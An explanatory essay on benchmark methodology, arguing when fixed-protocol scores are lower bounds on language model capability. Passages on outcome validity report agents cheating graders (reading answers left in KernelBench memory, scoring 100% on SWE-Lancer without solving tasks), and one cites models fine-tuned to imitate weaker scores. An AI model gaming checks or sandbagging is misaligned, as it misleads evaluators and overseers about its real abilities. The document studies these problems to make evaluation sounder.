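# Fixed-protocol benchmark scores as a lower bound on language model capability

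## How a language model's scaling curve is measured

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers and outside evaluators test these programs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) compares benchmarks to standardised tests. A scaling curve plots benchmark scores against model size or the amount of computation used in training. People use these curves to judge how fast the technology is improving and to guess where it will be in a few years. Evaluators usually put the questions to every model in the same way. Other ways of asking often get higher scores out of the same model, so researchers tend to read the standard score as a lower bound on what the model can do. Whether that reading is right depends on details of the measurement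 that most charts leave out.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training starts with one very large run, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This run produces a base model, which only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training is any training the developer applies afterwards. It includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. The chat assistants most people have used are post-trained models.

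Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common approximation is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per training token. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a little over 3 × 10²³ operations. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists a similar figure, 3.1 × 10²³. Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer. It grows with the number of tokens the model reads and writes, so writing a page of working takes far more compute than answering with a single letter.

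### From one question to one point

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Stanford University's HELM project, works through an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The question is which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state, and the options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. In the usual few-shot version, the evaluator writes a prompt containing five other anatomy questions with the correct letters filled in, then adds the new question and stops where the answer should go. The model can write only one token, at temperature 0, so it takes its most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The model gets 1 for the question if that token is the letter beside "homeostasis" and 0 otherwise.

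The evaluator does this for every question and takes the average. Call the model *m* and the protocol *p*, where the protocol is everything about the test except the model and the questions. The score on *n* questions is then

S(m, p) = (1/n) × [s₁(m, p) + s₂(m, p) + … + sₙ(m, p)],

with each *s* equal to 1 or 0. This average is the height of one point on the chart, and the model's training compute is its horizontal position.

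A curve needs several models, preferably ones that differ in little except size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports results for eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens. The largest is 1,400 times the size of the smallest, so on a linear axis the other seven would crowd against the left edge. The horizontal axis is therefore normally logarithmic, which means each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. The slope of the curve is then the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in compute, and its level is how high it sits.

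Keeping to one model family matters because, across the 30 models that Liang and colleagues tested, size reliably predicted accuracy within a family but was not a good predictor across all of them. A curve must also flatten as it nears 100%, the highest possible score. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the best model had reached 92.38% by September 2026, according to *Archived Benchmark* (2026) by the evaluation company Vals AI. The company has archived the test.

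### What a protocol fixes

A full description of a protocol would settle at least these things:

- the wording of the prompt, down to labels and line breaks
- how many worked examples it contains: none (zero-shot), one (one-shot) or a few (few-shot), and which ones
- whether the model may write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought
- sampling: the temperature, how many answers the model produces, and what the evaluator does with them if there is more than one
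- tools, such as a search engine or a computer on which to run code, together with the scaffold (or harness), the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when to stop
- the token limit, which caps the inference compute
- the scoring rule

Some of these sound like clerical matters, the scoring rule especially. But there is more than one way to mark even a multiple-choice test. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues did not ask the model to name a letter. They computed how probable the model found each option as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable option as its answer. For most tasks they adjusted for the length of the option. On three datasets they used a different correction,

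P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:"),

which divides out how likely the phrase is after a generic cue, so that an option does not win merely by being a common string of words. They chose it for those datasets because it raised scores on a separate development set.

The choice of prompt can change a benchmark score greatly. Liang and colleagues tested OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the best ending for a short passage. OPT scored 79.1%, among the best results of any model, when each ending was in its own zero-shot prompt. It scored 30.2%, not far above guessing, when all the endings were together in one five-shot prompt, laid out like an exam. An evaluator who had run only the exam version would have wrongly concluded that the model could hardly do the task.

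The first of two protocols is few-shot prompting, which GPT-3 made popular in 2020. Brown and colleagues drew K worked examples at random from a task's training set and placed them before the test question, without changing the model's parameters. K was typically between 10 and 100, which was how many examples fit in the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. The protocol varied between tasks. Where a task had a development set, Brown and colleagues tried several values of K on it and used the best one for the test, so even this early practice included some searching for a good prompt.

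HELM also started out few-shot, with the same five examples for every model. According to *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025), its leaderboards now commonly report zero-shot results, without chain of thought and at temperature 0. Instruction tuning made this change possible. A base model needs examples to show what kind of answer should come next, whereas a post-trained model can usually follow a plain request. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* dates the move to zero-shot testing to the introduction of instruction tuning. *VHELM* (2024), an extension of HELM to models that also take images, uses only zero-shot prompts on the ground that ordinary users mostly prompt that way. When Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, published an Arabic leaderboard in December 2025, it chose zero-shot prompts to make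 the tasks harder. It also switched off the "thinking" mode of models that had one and left out models that could not run without it. This was a considerable restriction, because many leading models by then reasoned at length before answering.

HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Many published comparisons still rely on its protocols.

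### Why evaluators hold the protocol fixed

The main reason to fix the protocol is to make models' scores comparable. Liang and colleagues wanted to test the language model, not a system built around it for one task, and they argued that this requires treating every model the same way. Before HELM, developers and other researchers had, on average, tested a model on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks. The papers that introduced two prominent models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no test dataset in common. Even when teams used the same task, one might have fine-tuned its model (trained it further on examples) while another had only prompted its model.

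A common protocol also stops each developer from choosing the conditions that suit its own model. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, re-ran MMLU on 25 models with standard prompts and compared the results with the developers' own figures. All eight closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than their developers had reported. Of the 17 models with downloadable weights, all but one scored within two points of the reported figure, and most of those scored slightly higher. Prompts chosen to flatter a model may well explain part of this pattern, but some developers had also tested internal versions that outsiders could not get, and the standard prompts did not suit every model equally well.

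Small changes in the prompt affect scores, so a score published without its exact prompt is hard to reproduce. Mai and Liang complained that many model papers left the prompt out. HELM publishes every prompt and every response.

Cost is also a reason to use a single fixed protocol. The original HELM study took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one task. The runs used about 12 billion tokens, with $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for open ones. Trying five protocols on every model and task would have multiplied the fees and GPU hours by roughly five, and letting models write out their reasoning would have increased them further.

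These are good reasons, but they all concern comparing scores between models or between evaluators, and they don't show that the chosen protocol brings out the best in any model. Liang and colleagues chose simple, generic prompts because they wanted developers to build models that respond well to plain language, and they acknowledged that more sophisticated prompting would certainly have produced stronger results. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), which otherwise praises HELM's standardisation, goes further and argues that the scores allow a comparison of models on one somewhat arbitrary set of questions but are not a robust evaluation of what the models can do.

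Identical wording does not guarantee an equal test. Liang and colleagues found that the multiple-choice format that gave the highest accuracy differed from model to model, and called this a fundamental problem for fair standardisation. When Mai and Liang gave Anthropic's Claude 3 the standard few-shot prompt, it replied in full sentences, but the scoring rule required a single letter. They added an instruction to answer with only a letter, for that model alone. Strictly speaking, this broke the fixed protocol, but with the original prompt the score would have reflected Claude's answer format rather than its knowledge.

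### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Adding that one instruction was a small act of elicitation, which means any method of getting a given model to perform better on a task, from rewording the prompt to brief fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under a stated protocol and its score under the best protocol known within stated limits. If Q is the set of known protocols that respect those limits, then

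gap(m, p) = max over q in Q of S(m, q) − S(m, p).

At its launch, Google's Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% on MMLU with ordinary five-shot prompting and 90.04% with a method called chain of thought with uncertainty routing. In this method, the model writes several solutions and the majority answer is used if enough of them agree; otherwise, the model's single default answer is used. If the limits allow several long answers to each question, the gap is at least 6.3 points. If they allow only one short answer, the 90.04% does not count and the known gap may be close to zero. A reported gap is therefore of little use unless the limits are reported with it.

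Google compared the 90.04% that Gemini Ultra scored with the special method to the reported 86.4% that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored with ordinary five-shot prompting. Mai and Liang rightly objected that this was not a controlled comparison. Without the special method, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, which is lower than GPT-4's score. The 83.7% figure is the one to use for comparing the two models under the same conditions, but it understates how well Gemini Ultra can do on MMLU by more than six points.

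The gap can differ between models on the same curve. Brown and colleagues noticed that the difference between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size. Their clearest case is LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. For the few-shot test, they recast the task as filling in a blank and showed the models several examples. Compared with the zero-shot test, this raised the largest model's score by 10 points, to 86.4%, and lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. The same eight models thus have two scaling curves on LAMBADA, and the few-shot curve is much steeper because it starts lower and ends higher.

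## What it means to call a benchmark score a lower bound

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of few-shot prompt. Standard prompts contained examples with only a question and an answer, while chain-of-thought prompts also included the reasoning in between. With chain-of-thought prompts, the largest models solved far more maths word problems, and scores rose steeply with model size on many reasoning tasks where they had barely risen before. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound" on what large language models can do. The meaning of this claim depends on how capability is defined and which other methods count, and they did not specify either.

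### The formal claim

Let S(m, p) again be the score of model *m* under protocol *p*, and let P be a set of protocols that includes *p*. Then

S(m, p) ≤ max over q in P of S(m, q).

This is true whatever the scores are, because *p* is in the set and the highest number in a set is at least as high as any other. The difference between the two sides is the elicitation gap, so the inequality means that the gap is never negative.

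Whether the bound is informative depends on the choice of P. If P contains only *p*, the two sides are equal and the bound is trivial. If P includes a prompt that lists the correct answers, the right-hand side is 100% for any model that can copy, which is also uninformative. The useful sets are in between, such as all prompts of up to 2,000 tokens with one short answer allowed, or everything a user could do for ten dollars a question. Adding protocols to P can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a lower bound for one set also holds for every larger set that contains it, while an upper bound may not.

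Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example where the choice of P matters a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (bugs that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory) in the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2. The Naptime project then ran the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts. (Whether one success in several attempts is enough for a capability is a separate question.) The original 5% was still a correct lower bound, but it was a very poor guide to what someone with a better scaffold could do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about one testing configuration if it doesn't state how those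 capabilities were elicited.

The right set of protocols P depends on why someone wants to know a model's capability. A company choosing a model cares about the protocols it is willing to pay for. For the risk that people will misuse a model, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators need to consider only what human attackers could get out of it, so the attackers' skill and money limit which protocols belong in P. Two evaluators with different purposes can therefore correctly assign different capabilities to the same model.

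### Why success and failure count differently

The argument for treating scores as lower bounds has three premises:

1. If a model genuinely completes a task under some protocol, it is able to do that task under those conditions.
2. If it fails, the cause may be the protocol and not a lack of ability.
3. Nobody can try every protocol.

One success is enough to show that some protocol in P works, and so that the model can do the task, but an evaluator would have to try every protocol to show that none works. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, and protocols can also differ in their tools, budget and number of attempts. Testing therefore can't prove that a model is unable to do a task.

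Plenty of evidence supports the second premise, such as OPT's poor HellaSwag score under the exam layout. Training can also hide an ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to imitate a weaker model's scores. It draws the usual conclusion that a claim that a model lacks some ability deserves no more trust than the attempts to elicit that ability.

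Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds at all, because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has got the best out of a model. This is logically right but too strong as a claim about evidence, because a failure can still make inability much more likely. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much one result can change our beliefs in a related setting, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Suppose a model capable of some behaviour would show it in 5% of trials, and an incapable model never would. A capable model would then get through 100 trials without showing it only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰), so a clean result is about 170 times more likely if the model is incapable. If the rate were one in 10,000, a capable model would get through 99% of the time, and a clean result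 would be almost no evidence of inability. Kaur finds that above a certain rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure, and that below it no benchmark of feasible size is enough.

A model's failure on a benchmark is evidence that it lacks an ability to the extent that the protocol would probably have brought out the ability if the model had it. A prompt that allows only a one-token answer would rarely reveal an ability to do long calculations, so failing under it is weak evidence. If many teams have spent months on better prompts and scaffolds and the model still fails, the evidence is much stronger, though never proof.

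### Right answers without the ability

The first premise applies to genuine successes. Barnett and Thiergart write that completing a task conclusively establishes the capability, which is reasonable when somebody has watched the model do the task. But a benchmark score counts the answers that a marking program accepted, and a model can get an answer accepted without having the capability.

The simplest way is to guess. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model can really answer. If the test has four options and the model guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is

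S = a + (1 − a)/4.

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 40% means it knows the answers to only 20% of the questions. The same correction lowers OPT's score on HellaSwag, which has four endings per question, from 30.2% to about 7%. Lucky answers are rarer when the model has to write the answer itself, but they still happen. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which Google's LaMDA model had reached the correct answer to a maths problem, and found that two had got there by coincidence.

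Agents, which are models that act through tools, can pass tests through a different kind of luck. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that only returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The GPT-4o agent may well have solved some of the harder tasks, but its total score doesn't show whether it did.

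Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions that a trustworthy score must meet. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target capability. Outcome validity means the marking program accepts the result if and only if the agent has done the task. The empty-response agent exposed a failure of task validity.

Failures of outcome validity fit a slightly more general formula. Suppose the program rejects a share *r* of correct work and accepts a share *f* of incorrect work. The expected score is

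S = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f.

Blind guessing among four options corresponds to *r* = 0 and *f* = 1/4. If *r* and *f* are both 10%, a model with a true success rate of 20% scores 26%, and a model with a true rate of 80% scores 74%. Only the second score is a valid lower bound, since the first exceeds the true rate. Scores also rise only four-fifths as fast as true rates, so marking errors can distort the slope of a scaling curve as well as its level.

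SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. An agent reads a report and changes the code, and hidden tests decide whether it has succeeded. The benchmark has had some errors that make scores too low and others that make them too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. Errors like this make the score too low, which weakens the lower bound but doesn't invalidate it.

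METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, looked for errors in the other direction. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%, which turned a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. The maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. The title has "many" rather than "most" because METR allowed for the human work that maintainers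 also reject, as joelbkr explains in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*.

Maintainers rejected some passing changes because they did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. These false passes make the score too high even as a measure of bug fixing. Other rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. They make the score too high only if it is read as the share of changes that a real project would accept. METR also declined to call the result a limit on capability. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thought that better prompting and elicitation could probably resolve many of the remaining problems. So the benchmark overstated how useful the agents' work was as submitted, but may have understated what the same models could do with feedback.

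OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Most problems again came from tests or descriptions that were unfair to correct solutions. But human reviewers judged that 9.4% of all tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, while OpenAI's agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

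An agent may also cheat by getting the grading program to accept work the agent has not done. KernelBench tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors. Zhu and colleagues report that the benchmark failed to clear the correct answers from the processor's memory, so a submitted program could read them instead of computing them. They also found that an agent could score 100% on another coding benchmark, SWE-Lancer, without resolving any of its tasks.

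### Leaked questions

A model can also pass because the test questions and answers were in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured this in four base models. The researchers let each model keep writing after it answered a few-shot question, and compared the output with the rest of the test set. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt.

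ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval (short programming problems) and 80% of GSM8K (school maths problems). It even copied a typing error ("examble") from one of the programming problems. The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
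|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjusted score can understate capability, since a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE's adjusted HumanEval score of 3.66% surely understates its programming ability. The adjusted score can also overstate capability, because the adjustment catches only exact copies. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval with stricter tests, yet only 6% of it counted as leaked, probably because its reference solutions are different. So even the adjusted score of 68.55 is not a guaranteed lower bound, although it is much safer than 85.17.

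In agent benchmarks, the leaked material may be the hidden tests. The same researchers gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When they asked the model to list its instructions, its list included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task didn't specify them. When the model was solving tasks normally, its output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

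Leakage can help a model pass an unfair test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter, edit_only, that the description didn't clearly call for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. A programmer with only the description would probably have failed. OpenAI also probed three models for contamination, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the problem text for some tasks.

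Training on similar questions that are not in the test is a different matter, because it may give the model a real ability.

### The best of many noisy runs

A score can be too high even if no question has leaked and every answer has been marked correctly. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on one model. With each of them the model's true accuracy is 60%, and the evaluator scores each prompt on its own 100 questions. Each score has a standard deviation of

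√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best score will therefore be near 60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69%. The winning prompt is no better than the rest, and on 100 new questions it would score about 60% again.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. On average, the maximum of several noisy scores is higher than the maximum of the true values behind them, so it's a mistake to treat the highest observed score as an estimate of the highest true accuracy. The formal inequality still holds, because 69% is the highest observed score.

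Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) prove in *SOTA or Luck?* that when competitors are equally good, the top score is inflated by about δ/√N, where N is the number of questions and δ is the expected largest error, measured on the scale of a single question. In the example, δ is about 0.92, so the inflation is 9.2 points with 100 questions and 2.9 points with 1,000. Trying more prompts increases δ, but slowly. With 100 questions, the best of 100 prompts would score about 12 points too high.

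The example gives each prompt its own questions, which makes the errors independent. Evaluators usually test every prompt on the same questions, and different prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about 4.6 points. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, study the same effect among versions of a model. They cite a report that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one leaderboard before a release and published the best. They calculate that, under a range of plausible correlations, 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

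Measured effects are smaller than in the worked example, but large enough to matter. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for good prompts for 11 models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro. The winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. That reference weights all the shortlisted prompts almost equally, so part of the difference arises because the winner really is a better prompt. In the same data, when the winner was chosen on half the questions and scored on the other half, over ten random splits, scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when the same questions were used for both. This drop is a better estimate of the part due to luck.

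Choosing the top model from a leaderboard tends to inflate the reported score, as choosing the top prompt does. Xu and colleagues estimate that the 79.2% score shared by the two leaders of SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points too high. Across 14 benchmarks, their estimates of the inflation in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

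The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another, as Brown and colleagues did when they picked the number of examples for GPT-3 on a development set. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this is necessary even though nobody is training the model, because the bias comes from choosing and scoring on the same data. An evaluator who fixes one protocol in advance avoids this bias for that model. Published elicitation gaps depend on a search for the best protocol, so they need more scrutiny than the standard scores they start from. A single score still has ordinary sampling error, which for a score of 60% on 100 questions is about 10 points either way at the 95% level.

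### From the test to the ability

A genuine success on a benchmark shows that a model can do tasks like those in it, but people usually want to know about something broader, such as mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as a construct, which is social scientists' term for a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, can't be measured directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as how strongly a benchmark score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. One check is convergent validity, which requires scores on different tests of the same ability to rise and fall together. Another is discriminant validity, which requires a test to correlate less closely with tests of other abilities.

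Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Their worked example, GSM8K, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses school word problems, and a program checks whether each answer exactly matches the right one. The reviewers judged it generally valid for school maths, but less clearly so for logical reasoning in general.

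Poor construct validity can make a score too high for the broad claim even when every success is genuine. AIME, a mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, bans calculators, so its questions contain numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues note that success on it would not predict performance on similar problems with larger numbers. Poor construct validity can also make a score too low. About a fifth of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed required a particular output format, which is difficult for some models for reasons unrelated to the ability under test.

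### The corrected claim

Let A(m, p) be the share of the benchmark's kind of task that model *m* would genuinely complete under protocol *p*, and let b(m, p) be the net number of points that the score owes to guessing, leaks, marking errors, cheating and lucky selection. Apart from sampling error,

max over q in P of A(m, q) ≥ A(m, p) = S(m, p) − b(m, p).

A fixed-protocol score is therefore a lower bound on a model's ability to do the kind of tasks in the test only after the evaluator has removed these inflations and allowed for sampling error. If *b* is negative, as it can be when strict tests reject good work, the raw score is already a safe bound. The size of *b* also varies between models. Marking leaked questions wrong lowered ERNIE's score by 16.6 points and Hy3's by only 1.3. Subtracting the same correction from every point on a scaling curve would therefore leave some points too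 high and others too low.

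## What counts as having a capability

Someone who asks how capable GPT-4 Turbo is at exploiting buffer overflow bugs could reasonably want its original 5%, the 71% it reached with Naptime, or the 100% it reached there in several attempts, because "capability" has at least three meanings:

- default capability: what the model does when someone asks it once, in the standard way
- reliable capability: what it does dependably under some protocol that a user could feasibly run
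- reachable capability: what it does at least once in many tries

More precisely, let πᵢ be the probability that the model solves problem *i* in a single attempt under a given protocol. Default capability is the average of πᵢ under the standard protocol. Reliable capability is the share of problems for which πᵢ is at least a threshold τ, such as 0.8, under the best feasible protocol. Reachable capability counts a problem if πᵢ is high enough for the model to succeed at least once in *k* attempts, where *k* may be in the hundreds. Naptime's 71% is only a rough guide to reliable capability because it is a first-attempt success rate and doesn't measure how often the model would succeed again on the same bug.

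A fixed-protocol score estimates default capability directly. It could therefore be a lower bound only on reliable or reachable capability.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they actually do on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate this with a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. The prompt and the sampling method affect a language model's performance as the lighting affects his. Harding and Sharadin complain that evaluators often ignore the distinction, as the psychologist Chaz Firestone had earlier said of comparisons between humans and machines.

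An obvious definition is that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most researchers work with something like this definition, which is close to reliable capability as defined above. They object that even reliable success can be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to reply "57" to whatever comes next, then asks for 23 + 34. The model will give the right answer every time, but this is no evidence that it can add.

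To rule out such cases, they borrow an old idea from the philosophy of action, that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. In their version, a model can do a task if there are conditions under which its output reliably succeeds, across questions, whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying" for convenience, without implying that the model has intentions.

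One proposed test of whether a model is trying to do a task looks at how its output responds to changes in the prompt. In an addition problem, the output should change when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, but not when the evaluator replaces "+" with "plus". The evaluator discards outputs that fail this test and calculates the success rate on the rest. A reply of "57" whatever the numbers are fails the test, and a memorised answer should fail for the same reason. The evaluator would also discard refusals, since declining to answer is not a failed attempt.

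The test is hard to apply to translation, where almost any change to the input matters, so the evaluator has no harmless changes to make. A model may also pass the test on only a few questions and do well on those, and Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few.

Their definition also leaves open how reliable a model has to be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts problems by the model's probability of solving them. Some are practically impossible for the model, some are above a "feasibility" threshold and count as capabilities, and the rest are in between. The threshold is meant to exclude lucky guesses, but it can be any number above 0 and up to 1, and the right choice depends on what the model is for.

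### Pass@k

The usual measure of reachable capability is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability π on each independent attempt, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − π)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ.

The benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over all its problems. Pass@k rises quickly with *k*, even for a model that is only guessing:

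| Chance of success per attempt | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 8% | 47% | 99% |
| Blind guess among 1,000 answers | 0.1% | 2% | 12% | 64% |
| Blind guess among 30 answers | 3.3% | 42% | 99% | 100% |
| Blind guess among 4 answers | 25% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

A model that solves a problem in one of every 200 attempts on average will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a four-option test, a program that picks letters at random will choose the correct answer at least once on about 99% of questions if it gets 16 attempts at each.

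In practice nobody knows π. The evaluator draws *n* samples, counts the *c* correct ones, and works out what share of all possible groups of *k* samples contains at least one correct answer:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 3 correct answers in 1,024 samples, this gives 33% at k = 128.

Pass@k gives credit for a correct answer even if a user couldn't tell it apart from the wrong ones. A user who wants a program and has good tests for it can keep the version that passes. But for a maths problem whose answer the user doesn't know, one right answer among 128 may be of no use.

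### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Pass@k is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems with automatically checkable answers. The trained models do much better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models may already have been able to solve the same problems occasionally. If so, the training made them more reliable without enabling them to solve new problems.

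Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using several models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They gave each base model and its reinforcement-trained version the same zero-shot prompt and drew many samples from both. The trained models scored higher with one sample per problem (*k* = 1), but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems they can solve.

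A model that is much weaker on a single attempt can score higher when both models get many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while the trained version has an 80% chance on 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the base model scores 2% and the trained version 56%. With 128 attempts (k = 128), where one success is enough to solve a problem, they score 92% and 70%.

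Some of the base models' successes might have been lucky, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 questions with an accuracy below 5%, and for 24 of them at least one solution had valid reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, the figure was 5 out of 6, leaving out one unclear case. They also found the same crossover in coding, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by guessing.

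Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object that large values of *k* reward luck. They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. If model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both score 50% on a single attempt. At *k* = 5, A scores 97% and B still scores 50%, but Cover@0.8 is 0% for A and 50% for B.

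The two measures have an exact relationship. If G(τ) is Cover@τ, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. At k = 128, half the weight is on thresholds below 0.54%, so the score mostly measures whether the model ever succeeds and gives very little information about how often.

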